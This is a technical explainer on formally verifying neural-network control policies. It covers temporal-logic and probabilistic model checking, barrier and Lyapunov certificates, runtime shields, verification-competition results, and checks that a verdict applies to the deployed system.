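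The check that Marzari and colleagues describe starts by labelling every state with the facts that hold there, such as "target" or "zone". A program then translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels along a trajectory and remembers what matters for the goal. For "eventually reach the target and never enter the zone", three automaton states are enough:

| Automaton state | After no label | After "target" | After "zone" |
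|---|---|---|---|
| searching | searching | arrived | failed |
| arrived | arrived | arrived | failed |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

Finally, the program combines the two systems into their product, in which each state pairs an environment state with an automaton state. A trajectory violates the goal if it enters "failed" or stays in "searching" forever. Over a limited horizon, the user has to replace "eventually" with "within N steps", because a robot that hasn't arrived after N steps might still arrive later.

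The product can become very large. With 10,000 environment states, the three-state automaton above gives 30,000 pairs. If the robot has to visit ten rooms in any order, the automaton needs a separate state for each possible set of rooms already visited. That makes 2^10 = 1,024 automaton states and about 10 million pairs. Continuous variables can also make the number of environment states large. Dividing four of them into 100 intervals each produces 100 million cells, and that number is then multiplied by the number of automaton states.

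Cells also make the result less precise. If some states in cell A lead to cell B, and some states in B lead to the zone, the product contains a path from A to the zone. But the robot may enter B in one corner when only states in another corner lead to the zone. A path in the product is therefore only a possible counterexample, and the user should confirm it by simulation.

The survey's formal definition includes the policy, the automaton, the initial states and the formula, but not the dynamics of the environment. It can't be used until the dynamics are added, because without them there are no trajectories to check.

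### Random dynamics

When an action can have several outcomes, the probability of a violation may matter more than whether one is possible. Probabilistic model checking computes this probability from the transition probabilities. Once the policy is fixed, each state of the product moves to the next with known probabilities, so the probability of reaching the goal is the solution of a system of linear equations.

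Suppose that a robot moves along a corridor from a start cell through a middle cell to a target. From the start, it reaches the middle with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays put. From the middle, it reaches the target with probability 0.9, slips back to the start with probability 0.08, and slides into the forbidden zone with probability 0.02. Let p be the chance of reaching the target before the zone. It is the same from the start and the middle, since the only way out of the start leads to the middle:

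p = 0.9 + 0.08·p, so p = 0.9 / 0.92 ≈ 97.8%

This figure is for arrival with no time limit. The chance of arriving from the start within two steps is only 81%, and within three steps 89%, so the question has to specify the horizon.

The result depends on the transition probabilities, which are usually estimates. If the robot slides into the zone 4% of the time and the target's share falls to 88%, p drops to 95.7%. Continuous states again have to be grouped into cells, and different points in one cell may have different transition probabilities. The calculation then has to use a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability, and it returns a range for p.

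Marzari and colleagues cite 2019 work by Hasanbeig and others as their representative example. Its title describes control synthesis, which means producing a policy that satisfies a formula. Someone who already has a trained policy needs only the part of such a method that checks a policy against the formula.

Sampling trajectories requires much less computation. If 4,603 independent episodes all satisfy the specification, then with 99% confidence the policy violates it in fewer than 0.1% of episodes. The calculation is the same as for single inputs, except that each sample is a whole episode. If some episodes fail, a sample of about 26,500 is enough to estimate the success rate to within one percentage point at the same confidence. Neither sample size depends on the horizon. However, the guarantee applies only to the simulator and the distribution of starting states used in the test. Sampling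 is also impractical for very rare failures, since showing with 99% confidence that fewer than one episode in a million ends in a crash takes 4.6 million episodes without one.

### Policies with memory

Many robots can't observe everything that matters, so developers give their policies a memory. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates it with every observation. The network's action depends on both the observation and the hidden state, so the hidden state is part of the closed-loop system's state, along with position and speed.

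Marzari and colleagues define a violation for such a policy as an unsafe output for some *feasible* hidden state, one that a real history of interaction can produce. The difficulty is finding out which hidden states are feasible. Suppose that a robot always sees exactly one obstacle, either on its left or on its right, and stores two running averages:

```
h1 ← 0.5·h1 + 0.5·(1 if the obstacle is on the left, otherwise 0)
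h2 ← 0.5·h2 + 0.5·(1 if the obstacle is on the right, otherwise 0)
```

If both memory values start at 0.5, they always add up to 1. A box around the possible values contains every pair of values between 0 and 1, including (0, 0), which would mean the robot has seen nothing for a long time. The policy may sensibly speed up in that case, and the verifier would report a violation that can't happen. Linear bounds would preserve this simple relationship, but trained networks have far more complicated ones. The policy's actions also determine what it sees next, so retraining changes which memory values are possible.

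Such enclosures are still sound, so a "safe" answer is valid if the rest of the model is right. But they lead to many "unknown" answers and false alarms. Researchers are still working on tighter sets. For example, *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, in which some factors can only be −1 or 1, so one set can describe several separate pieces.

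Another approach, which Marzari and colleagues attribute to Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), replaces the network's memory with a finite number of memory states. A model checker can then combine the resulting finite-state controller with a finite model of the environment and check temporal-logic properties. This assumes that such a model exists and that the controller acts like the network. If the two ever choose different actions, the proof applies only to the controller. A developer can avoid this problem by deploying the controller instead of the network, if it performs well enough.

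The number of memory states can also grow quickly. Sixteen hidden units with three levels each have 43 million combinations. The survey's table lists this method as step-wise, even though it is meant to check claims about whole trajectories.

Every hidden state in a sampled episode comes from an actual run, so sampling avoids hidden states that could never occur. For a recurrent policy with more than a few hidden units, sampling is often the only practical option, but its guarantee is probabilistic.

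### Teams of agents

With several agents, the state includes every agent's position and memory. Four robots with four state variables each have 16 variables in total, and dividing each variable's range into ten intervals gives 10^16 cells. This growth is a reason to consider verifying the agents one at a time.

Marzari and colleagues define a violation by a cooperative team as a case where at least one agent has a feasible hidden state that leads to an unsafe output. They note that the checks can run in parallel, but they also ask when checking agents separately is enough to guarantee the team's safety.

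Checking each policy separately isn't enough when the danger comes from a combination of actions. Suppose two robots approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides and can't see each other until they are inside. Each robot must not enter if it sees that the doorway is occupied. Both policies pass their checks, but both robots see an empty doorway, enter, and collide. Neither action is wrong by itself, so no unsafe output set for a single robot describes the failure. A stricter rule that forbids entering whenever another robot *might* be there would prevent the collision, but then neither robot could ever go through.

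A joint check puts both policies into one model and looks for a trajectory that ends in a collision. This finds the failure and is practical for two or three small networks. For larger teams, the developer can add a rule that makes separate checks sufficient. For example, one robot may enter only during even minutes and the other only during odd minutes, and each must leave before its minute ends. A verifier can check each robot against its own half of the rule, and the two proofs together rule out a collision if the robots' clocks agree.

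## Guaranteeing safety without a time limit: certificates and runtime shields

Closed-loop reachability repeats its calculation for every step, so it can only cover a limited number of steps. A certificate removes this limit by proving that no single step can lead out of a given set of states. If that set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system stays safe forever. Finding such a set is the hard part. A shield uses the same kind of set at runtime and replaces any action that could lead out of it.

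### How one step can cover all steps

The scalar system from the previous section is a convenient example. Its policy halves x at every step, and a disturbance w, such as wind, now pushes the state in either direction:

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + w

Suppose all states with |x| above 1 are unsafe, and consider the set of states with |x| at most 1. If w never exceeds 0.4, the next state from anywhere in this set is at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 = 0.9, so it is also in the set. The same argument applies at every later step.

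If w can reach 0.6, a state at 1 can move to 1.1, and the certificate fails. The system is unsafe in this case, since a steady disturbance of 0.6 takes it from 0 to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.05. But a certificate can also fail when the policy is safe, so a failure on its own means "unknown". If the unsafe states began at 1.5 instead, this certificate would still fail, but the set with |x| at most 1.2 would prove the policy safe, because 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.2.

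A barrier function B describes such a set with a number that is zero or negative inside it and positive outside. It has to meet three conditions:

- **Safe start:** B is at most 0 at every initial state.
- **Separation:** B is positive at every unsafe state.
- **No crossing:** if B is at most 0 now, it is at most 0 after the next step, whatever the disturbance.

For the loop, B(x) = |x| − 1. Many papers use the opposite sign, with positive values inside the safe set, so readers should check the convention before copying a condition.

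The stopping-distance rule for the car is also a barrier function. With braking at 4 m/s², B is v²/8 minus the distance to the obstacle. While the car brakes, both terms shrink by the same amount, so B never rises.

### Proving arrival as well as safety

A barrier function doesn't show that the system ever gets anywhere. A robot that stands still satisfies it. For a claim about arrival, control engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which works like a distance to the target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in the region, and falls at every step. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require it to fall by at least a fixed share κ:

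V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(current state)

With κ = 0.1, V drops below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps, so the condition also limits how long the system takes to get close to the target. In the loop without a disturbance, V = x² falls to a quarter of its value at every step. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system converges to the target, and a Lyapunov function proves that a given set of states lies inside it.

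Many policies break the condition very close to the target. A disturbance of 0.4, for example, can move the state from 0 to 0.4. A deep Q-learning policy can have the same problem without any disturbance, because it may have no action that keeps the state still. If it can only move x by 0.1 to the left or right, then at x = 0.02 it moves to −0.08, which is farther from the target.

The usual remedy is to leave out a small area around the target and check only a shell, c1 ≤ V ≤ c2. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* does this for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system with two variables. In continuous time, a state can't cross the shell outwards if V falls everywhere in it. In discrete time, a single step might jump from the inner area over the shell, so the user also has to check how far one step from the inner area can go. For the policy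 with steps of 0.1, V = |x| falls whenever |x| is above 0.05, and a step from |x| ≤ 0.05 ends at most 0.1 from the target. The state therefore comes within 0.1 of the target and stays there.

### Turning the conditions into a step-wise query

Engineers can write certificates by hand for simple systems. For a neural network policy in a nonlinear environment, researchers often train a second network as the certificate. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) trains a controller and a barrier function together, then uses a verifier to check that the learned function meets the barrier conditions. Verification is essential because training uses only sampled states, and the function may violate the conditions between them.

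The check doesn't need a special verifier. The user joins the policy, the dynamics and the certificate into one network and runs a step-wise query on it. For the loop, the no-crossing condition becomes:

```
-2 ≤ x ≤ 2,   -0.4 ≤ w ≤ 0.4        (input set X)
u  = 0.5·ReLU(-x) - 0.5·ReLU(x)     (policy)
x' = x + u + w                      (dynamics)
b  = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) - 1         (certificate now)
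b' = ReLU(x') + ReLU(-x') - 1       (certificate after the step)
b ≤ 0  and  b' > 0                  (unsafe output set Y)
```

With these limits, the query has no solution, so the certificate holds. If w can reach 0.6, a solver can return x = 1 and w = 0.6, which gives b = 0 and b' = 0.1. The other two conditions are checked with smaller queries on the certificate alone, one over the initial states and one over the unsafe states.

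This query contains one copy of the policy and two of the certificate, however long the system runs. If the policy has 300 ReLU units, the certificate has 100 and the dynamics need none, the query has 500 units, compared with 30,000 for a claim about 100 steps. However, X is now the whole state space instead of a small box around one state. Most units can be either active or inactive over such a large set, so the verifier usually has to split the problem into many cases.

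Developers can design the certificate to meet some of the conditions automatically. Yang and colleagues define V as the absolute difference between a network's outputs at the current state and at the target, plus a second term that is positive everywhere except at the target. Whatever the network's weights, V is then zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so the verifier only has to check that V decreases.

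Continuous time is harder because the condition is on the certificate's rate of change, which is its slope multiplied by the system's velocity. The slope and velocity both depend on the state, so the verifier has to bound a product, as it does for attention layers. The slope of a ReLU network also jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the technique behind CROWN to check barrier functions faster.

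### Certifying a larger region

Most verifiers work on boxes, but the set of states where V is below some value ρ usually has a curved boundary. Earlier methods proved the decrease condition over a whole box, then certified only the largest such set that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues point out that this produces a smaller region than necessary and makes the proof unnecessarily hard, because the box contains states that the final guarantee doesn't cover.

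Their method certifies all the states in the box with V below ρ, including where the edge of the box cuts the curve off. For every state in the box, the verifier has to show that one of two things is true:

- V falls by the required share, and the next state is still in the box.
- V is at least ρ, so the state is outside the certified set.

They illustrate the difference with two variables that each shrink by 10% per step, the square where both lie between −1 and 1, and V = x1² + x2². The earlier methods certify only the disc inside the square, which is 78.5% of its area, whereas the new method certifies the whole square. With six variables that behave the same way, the ball would fill only 8% of the box, so the gain can be much larger in higher dimensions.

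Yang and colleagues then use bisection to search for the largest ρ that passes. They check each candidate with α,β-CROWN, after adapting its splitting rule to cut at the target, where V hardly changes and the bounds must be tightest.

The paper's main results are for a pendulum and a two-dimensional quadrotor whose controllers don't receive the full state. The pendulum's controller observes only the angle. Another network estimates the true state, and the estimation error becomes part of the state that the certificate has to cover, so the pendulum's certificate covers four variables instead of two. According to the paper, these are the first formal guarantees for neural network controllers and state estimators of this kind.

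The analysis allows for uncertainty about the initial state but not for wind or sensor noise. The researchers trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together, using quick gradient attacks to find violations during training and the verifier only at the end. This shows that developers can produce policies that come with a certificate, but not that an existing policy trained only for reward is likely to have one that a verifier can confirm.

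### Two certificate benchmarks in the 2025 competition

The 2025 neural network verification competition included a benchmark called cersyve, which covers nine common control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network already combines the policy, dynamics, constraints and certificate, and has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The verifier has to show that the certificate respects the safety constraints and that no step leaves its safe set, for all states in a bounded state space. For each task, the designers supply a pre-trained certificate and a fine-tuned one. That would make 18 instances, but the results reported by Kaulen and colleagues cover 12:

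| Tool | Proved | Violated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 100 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 | 83.3 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 | 66.7 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 | 50 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| CORA | 6 | 5 | 0 |

CORA got 11 of the 12 instances right, but the penalty for one incorrect result reduced its score to zero. Half the certificates were valid and half were faulty, which could mean that the pre-trained ones fail and the fine-tuned ones pass, but the totals don't separate pre-trained from fine-tuned certificates.

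Faulty certificates were easy to expose, but valid ones were much harder to confirm. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and optimisation, found counterexamples for all six faulty certificates. Only α,β-CROWN confirmed all six valid ones without an error elsewhere. These networks are tiny compared with the image classifiers in the same competition, yet five of the seven tools settled at least 95% of the instances on one image benchmark, MetaRoom. The certificates are probably harder to confirm because the input set is large.

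The other benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, tests Lyapunov functions for a two-dimensional quadrotor with six state variables. Each instance is a test of whether the stability condition holds in a randomly chosen shell. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 instances, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. It is the only tool with a result, and its own team proposed the benchmark, so the result doesn't show how other tools would perform. The developers report that a new technique, which discards already settled parts of a subproblem, cut the running time for Lyapunov functions by more than half.

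LSNC-ReLU also represents the dynamics with a network, trained to approximate the quadrotor so that the whole problem contains only ReLUs. A proof therefore applies to the approximation. To extend it to the quadrotor, a user would have to bound the approximation error and add it to the query as a disturbance, which makes the condition harder to satisfy.

### Shields: replacing unsafe actions

If a policy has no certificate, the developer can retrain it or add a shield. In the loop with a disturbance of up to 0.6, the policy's action u = −0.5·x can let the state move from 1 to 1.1. The action u = −x would cancel the current state and leave only the disturbance, so the next state would be at most 0.6.

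Before each step, the shield computes the worst next state that the policy's action allows, which is 0.5·|x| + 0.6. If this is at most 1, which holds when |x| is at most 0.8, the shield lets the action through. Otherwise, it replaces the action with u = −x. The shielded policy never leaves the safe set, although the policy alone does.

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule for a shield. The developer supplies a fallback policy and a set of states that includes all the initial states and no unsafe ones, and that the fallback never leaves. At each step, the shield uses a worst-case model of the environment to compute a region containing every state that could follow the proposed action. If the whole region lies within the set, the shield allows the action; otherwise, it uses the fallback's action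 instead.

This rule guarantees that there is always a safe action, because every step ends in the set and the fallback can keep the system there from any state in it. Without such a guarantee, a shield can reach a state with no safe action. Suppose the motor in the example can only produce actions between −0.5 and 0.5. From x = 0.9, the action −0.5 leads to 1.0 at worst, so a shield that checks only one step ahead allows it. But from 1.0, even the best action can lead to 1.1. The shield can then only choose the least harmful action or trigger an emergency stop, and safety is no longer guaranteed.

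No other shield design would help here, because the disturbance is stronger than the motor and can push the state out of any limited range. It is better to discover this before deployment, by trying to prove the condition on the fallback.

A control barrier function requires, without naming a fallback policy, that at every state in the safe set at least one available action keeps the system inside the set. This condition is weaker than the one for a fixed policy, whose own action must keep the system inside. It is also more awkward to verify, because the verifier has to show that some action works at every state. With three discrete actions, the user can add units that compute the lowest certificate value any of them leads to, then check that value. With continuous actions, the user can choose a specific fallback policy, which turns the problem back into an ordinary query.

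Shields can also be built from temporal logic formulas. In Corsi and colleagues' approach, a developer writes formulas such as "always avoid collisions", and a program synthesizes a shield that corrects any action that would violate them. If an obstacle is on the left and the policy chooses to turn left, the shield may turn right instead. The approach requires access to the environment's dynamics. The replacement action is guaranteed only to satisfy the formulas, so it may be a poor choice for the task.

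### What shields have achieved

Anderson and colleagues developed REVEL to keep an agent safe during training. The fallback is a piecewise linear policy, which is much easier to verify than a network. Training alternates between improving the network behind the shield and fitting a new, provably safe fallback that imitates it. The verifier never has to analyse the network itself. This was necessary in practice because the verifiers of the time could not verify any network from the REVEL benchmarks within half an hour.

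REVEL was tested on ten control tasks with continuous states and actions, against DDPG, a standard training method, and CPO, which penalises unsafe behaviour during training. DDPG and CPO both violated the safety property on eight of the ten tasks, in the worst cases thousands of times per training run. REVEL's policies were safe under the worst-case model throughout, and they performed about as well as DDPG's or better on seven tasks. Updating the fallback improved performance on four tasks compared with keeping the original, which tended to intervene too early.

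Most of the computation went into the fallback. Updates took about a minute in total for a cruise control task but 7.7 hours for one of the obstacle tasks. The researchers also had to build the worst-case models by hand. Although the shield rule can guarantee safety for all time, the tests used safety properties with a time limit, so they are better evidence for replacing actions than for proving safety without a time limit.

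Corsi and colleagues added a shield to policies that were already trained. In Particle World, the five policies had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without the shield and no collisions with it. All five had passed 100 trials, but rates this low are easy to miss in so few trials.

The full shield made episodes in Particle World take more than 30 times as long to compute. In the robot navigation task, they took 4.4 to 4.8 times as long. Using a map of where the policy was safe reduced this to between 1.5 and 3.6 times, but the guarantee was then only probabilistic. The extra computation also depends on the size of the specification, which had 1,000 formulas in each task. REVEL's check is simpler because it only has to enclose the next states and compare them with a known set.

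| | REVEL | Verification-guided shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Safe hand-built fallback | Trained policy |
| Guarantee | Every outcome in the worst-case model | Every input in Particle World; probabilistic in navigation |
| Safety result | No violations possible within the model | Collisions in Particle World fell to zero |
| Main cost | Up to 7.7 hours of fallback updates in training | 13 to 22 times the computation per episode in Particle World, 1.5 to 3.6 times in navigation |

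Marzari and colleagues say in their survey that shielding has mainly worked in small, discrete domains. Both studies partly contradict this because their state spaces are continuous, but their tasks are still small.

The survey also lists a 2025 method by Marzari and others that combines barrier functions with probabilistic enumeration and monitors the policy at runtime. Its guarantee is probabilistic, which is a more serious limitation for a certificate than for a single decision, because proof by induction requires the no-crossing condition to hold at *every* step. If each step has a 0.1% chance of leaving the safe set, the system has a 37% chance of staying inside for 1,000 steps, which take 100 seconds at ten decisions per second.

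To keep the total risk over one hour below 1%, the probability of failure at each step can be at most about 1 in 3.6 million. Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 17 million samples without a failure, drawn from the states the policy visits. A probabilistic certificate should therefore include a time horizon, as closed-loop reachability does.

### Does the burden go away?

The survey is right to recommend neuro-symbolic methods for long horizons and to warn that they "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". How much work remains depends on what the user has to verify.

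A learned certificate removes the dependence on the time horizon, but most of the difficulty remains because the verifier has to prove a condition over the whole state space, and the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Both competition benchmarks have at most six state variables, and most of the tools struggled to confirm valid certificates at that size.

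A shield with a simple fallback avoids much of this. The verifier only has to analyse the fallback, so the policy can be any size and can even change after deployment. The developer still has to find a fallback and build a worst-case model. This often takes engineering knowledge, but many machines already have a safe fallback, such as braking to a stop or hovering. However, the shield has to run during operation and can make the robot slower or more cautious.

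Both approaches still depend on the model. A proof for all time that assumes a disturbance of at most 0.4 doesn't apply if the real disturbance reaches 0.6.

### When to look for a certificate

A certificate is the better choice when the system has to run indefinitely or start from many states. In the previous section, covering a wide range of starting positions for the unicycle would have taken about 250,000 reachability proofs. A single certificate could cover all those positions, if someone can find one. Certificates also suit problems whose safety rule already looks like a barrier function. The spacecraft docking task, for example, has a speed limit that depends on distance. No tool could complete the proof for this task from the full initial set, so it may be worth trying to prove that no single step breaks the speed limit, perhaps after tightening it slightly.

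Closed-loop reachability is usually easier than finding a certificate when the manoeuvre is short and the initial set is small. It can prove a policy safe for 5 seconds even if the policy would eventually fail, in which case no certificate for all time can exist.

Several other situations make a certificate unlikely:

- **Unlimited disturbances.** If w follows a normal distribution, any limited range of x has some chance of being left at every step, so the system will eventually leave it.
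- **Changing targets.** A robot that patrols between two rooms never settles in either one, so it has no Lyapunov function for a single target. A barrier function may still exist.
- **Camera images or long histories.** The joined network needs a model of how the next image follows from the current one and the action, and the state space becomes far too large to check.
- **Unknown dynamics.** Without a model of the next state, the user can't even write down the no-crossing condition.

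The certificate is improving if training on counterexamples makes violations rarer and smaller. If the counterexamples only move to other parts of the state space, or the certified region shrinks towards the target, the certificate network may be too simple, or no certificate may exist.

The user can find out which by simulating the policy from each counterexample with the worst disturbances. If a trajectory enters the unsafe states, no certificate for this policy can include that starting point, and the policy needs retraining or a shield. If all the trajectories stay safe, it makes sense to try a larger certificate network or a different safe set.

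## Checking that a verdict can be trusted

A verdict is only useful if the verifier works correctly, the network it checked is the one that runs on the robot, and the property captures what matters. Each of these can fail without any sign in the verdict, so each needs its own check.

### When the verifier is wrong

The annual competition exposes some errors because it runs many tools on the same problems. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run it through the network. For 2025, Kaulen and colleagues scored the results twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if the replayed output violated the property exactly, while the second allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The counts of incorrect results, which include missing counterexamples, were:

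| Tool | Exact replay | Tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

Every tool has the same number of correct "violated" answers in both scorings. The tolerance only turned "safe" answers from correct to incorrect.

Such a small tolerance matters because computers round the results of arithmetic. A standard 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In this format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so the same counterexample may have a margin of −0.0000003 on one machine and 0.0000002 on another. A replay with no tolerance on the second machine rejects the counterexample, so the "safe" answer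 it contradicts still counts as correct.

On the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, two tools earned points for contradictory answers. NNV reported 190 of the 200 instances as safe and α,β-CROWN reported 29 as violated, so they disagreed on at least 19. Under exact replay, neither tool received a penalty and NNV came first. With the tolerance, NNV had 19 errors and its benchmark score fell from 100 to 0.

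The higher error counts are probably correct for CORA and NeuralSAT. CORA's 18 extra errors and NeuralSAT's 12 match the number of "safe" answers each gave on SoundnessBench, where every instance had a known counterexample. SobolBox's 382 extra errors all come from the sentence classifiers and make up almost half of its "safe" answers there. Its developer calls those answers unsound.

But a tolerance can also make a correct answer look wrong. In the toy network with c = 2.0000005, the lowest margin is 0.0000005, so the policy is safe, but with a tolerance of one millionth, (1, 0) would still count as a counterexample. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly and computed all outputs with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that misses the unsafe set by at most 0.0001 earns points, but it can't overturn another tool's "safe"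 answer.

The simplest protection against rounding errors is to require a margin of at least, say, 0.001 instead of accepting any margin above 0. A "safe" verdict then remains valid if rounding changes the margin by less than 0.001. According to its developers, PyRAT accounts for rounding only when it runs on a CPU.

An error count is also little help in working out how a tool failed. Agate had 955 incorrect results in 2026, partly because a last-minute bug made it write invalid counterexamples. A user would notice an invalid counterexample by running it, but a false "safe" answer comes with no counterexample to run.

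### Tests with known answers

Comparing tools reveals a false "safe" answer only if one of them finds the counterexample, which is unlikely on some benchmarks. The vision transformer benchmark, for example, has few violated instances, and its designers warn that it may not reveal unsound tools.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) solves this by planting counterexamples. It trained networks to give wrong answers at chosen points but correct, robust answers on most other inputs, so that gradient attacks would not find the planted points. The full set has 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with 206 hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

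All 50 instances in the benchmark's 2025 competition version had a counterexample, so every "safe" answer was wrong. But a tool that always answered "unknown" would have made no errors, so this version did not test whether a tool can prove true claims. The 2026 version also contains instances that several tools proved safe. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result that year came from this benchmark.

SAT ReLU, the benchmark of logic puzzles, tests whether a verifier can both find counterexamples and prove safety, because only half of its instances have a counterexample. In 2025, PyRAT found all 50 violations but proved only nine of the 50 safe instances, leaving the other 41 undecided. It gave no wrong verdicts, so it was sound on this test. The networks have a single hidden layer and only ReLU units, so the benchmark can't reveal bugs in a verifier's code for convolutions or attention.

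Users can build a similar test from their own policy. They run the policy on 100,000 random inputs from X, note the lowest margin, and ask the verifier whether the margin always stays above that value plus 0.001. The verifier should return "violated", and "safe" would reveal a bug. Users can also check that every sampled output lies inside the computed enclosure, as ACT, one of the 2026 entrants, does with its own bounds.

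A second verifier helps most if it shares no code with the first. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN share a bounding library, so a bug there could make both return the same wrong verdict.

### Proofs that another program can check

A "safe" answer usually comes without evidence, unlike a "violated" one. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that mature verifiers are too complex to prove correct directly. Instead, the verifier can produce a proof for a much simpler program, called a proof checker, to confirm.

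For a solver such as Marabou, the proof is a tree with the same splits as the search. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes each leaf as containing a list of multipliers for the linear constraints in that case. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding the results gives an obvious contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution.

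In the toy network with c = 2.5, a violation requires the two units to add up to at least 2.5. With a2 for the output of the second unit, the whole proof fits in a table:

| Case | A violation requires | Multipliers and constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 2·x1 ≥ 2.5 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
| First active, second inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
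| First inactive | a2 ≥ 2.5 | 1 × (a2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1), 0.5 × (x1 ≤ 1), 0.5 × (−x2 ≤ 1) | 2.5 ≤ 2 |

According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the checker first confirms that the root of the tree matches the original query. It then visits every node and computes the sums. The last case also uses the upper line over the second ReLU, so the checker has to confirm that this line follows from a permitted rule. The checker never has to search, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

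The main drawback is the proof's size. It grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that even small networks may need a lot of memory. For example, a million leaves with 1,000 multipliers each would take about 8 GB at eight bytes per number. Checking time also grows with proof size, since the checker has to read the whole proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is one attempt to make these proofs smaller.

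Few tools offer proofs. Marabou produces proofs that cover several piecewise-linear functions, and it has a built-in checker, according to Cordeiro and colleagues. Researchers have written a separate checker in a language that let them prove the checker correct. NeuralSAT's developers have published work on generating and checking proofs. But none of the 13 tool descriptions in the 2026 competition report mentions proof output as a feature, and the organisers call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal. Probabilistic verifiers don't yet have an equivalent to these proofs. A practical compromise is to run a fast tool on all queries and a proof-producing one on the few that matter most.

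### When the verified network is not the deployed one

Researchers often change a network to make it easier to verify. For example, one competition benchmark is based on a database index that uses a tree of small networks, with a switch that selects the next one. Most verifiers could not handle the switch, so the designers trained a single larger network instead. The single network is fine for comparing tools, but a proof about it doesn't apply to the original tree.

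Exporting a policy to a different format can also change it. Running both versions on logged observations and comparing their scores is a basic check. If no score differs between versions by more than 0.01, the gap between two scores changes by at most 0.02, so a proof with a margin above 0.02 still applies. Comparing scores on logged observations can't establish that 0.01 is the maximum difference, though. A tool that accepts VNN-LIB 2.0 queries that include both networks, such as PyRAT, can search all of X for a larger one.

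Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory and time, makes larger changes. If 8-bit weights cover the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, and rounding can change each weight by up to 0.004. In a unit with 64 inputs between −1 and 1, this can change the weighted sum by up to about 0.25. The developer should verify the network with the rounded weights. The latest version of NNV can also verify a range of weights at once. If the robot also rounds the values between layers, the query has to allow for that error as well.

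The verdict also depends on the software around the network. Many training programs subtract a running mean from each observation and divide by a running standard deviation, and they may store these numbers outside the network file. With a mean of 5 m/s, a speed of 10 m/s becomes 2.5 if the standard deviation is 2, but 2.0 if it is 2.5. A user who verifies with one value and deploys with the other has checked the wrong speeds. If the numbers update during operation, the policy changes too. The best solution is to freeze them and merge the scaling into the first layer, which also lets the user write X in ordinary units.

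A filter on the observations can make a true claim useless. Suppose the car from the earlier example averages its last five distance readings, taken every 0.1 seconds. At 10 m/s, the average is 2 m more than the current distance. A proof that the policy brakes when its input is 13.5 m or less therefore guarantees braking only once the obstacle is 11.5 m away. The stopping distance is 12.5 m, so the car could still hit the obstacle at 2.8 m/s.

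Software that processes the chosen action can cause similar problems. If the car switches actions only after three identical choices in a row, it starts to brake 0.2 seconds later and travels another 2 m. Some systems pick actions at random according to the policy's probabilities. If braking has a probability of 0.9, a verifier that assumes the car always takes the most probable action reports "safe", but the car doesn't brake in one decision out of ten.

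The developer can catch most of these differences by recording raw sensor data and final motor commands on the robot, then running the sensor data through the verified model. If the model's commands don't match the recorded ones, the model is missing a component. The developer then has to add that component to the query or widen X to allow for its effect.

### When the property misses what matters

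A proof covers only the states in X, which may be a tiny part of the input space. Suppose a developer verifies 10,000 boxes that each span 5% of every input's range. With four inputs, the boxes cover at most 6.25% of the whole input space. With eight inputs, they cover less than one part in two million.

As with failing regions, how often the policy visits a verified box matters more than the box's volume, so the developer should log new runs of the final policy and measure what share of decisions fall inside verified boxes. If only 60% do, even a perfect result doesn't cover the other 40%.

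A property can also be vacuous, meaning that it holds for reasons unrelated to how well the policy works. The simplest case is an empty X. A car that always brakes also satisfies every rule that requires braking near obstacles, so it makes sense to add a second property, such as not braking when the road is clear for 100 m. Another test is to run the query on a few networks with random weights, since if they pass too, the property is very easy to satisfy.

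The share of "safe" answers means little without the share of "unknown" ones. Ladner and colleagues' results for the same 200 CIFAR-100 instances illustrate this:

| Tool | Safe | Violated | Unknown or timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 81 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 167 |

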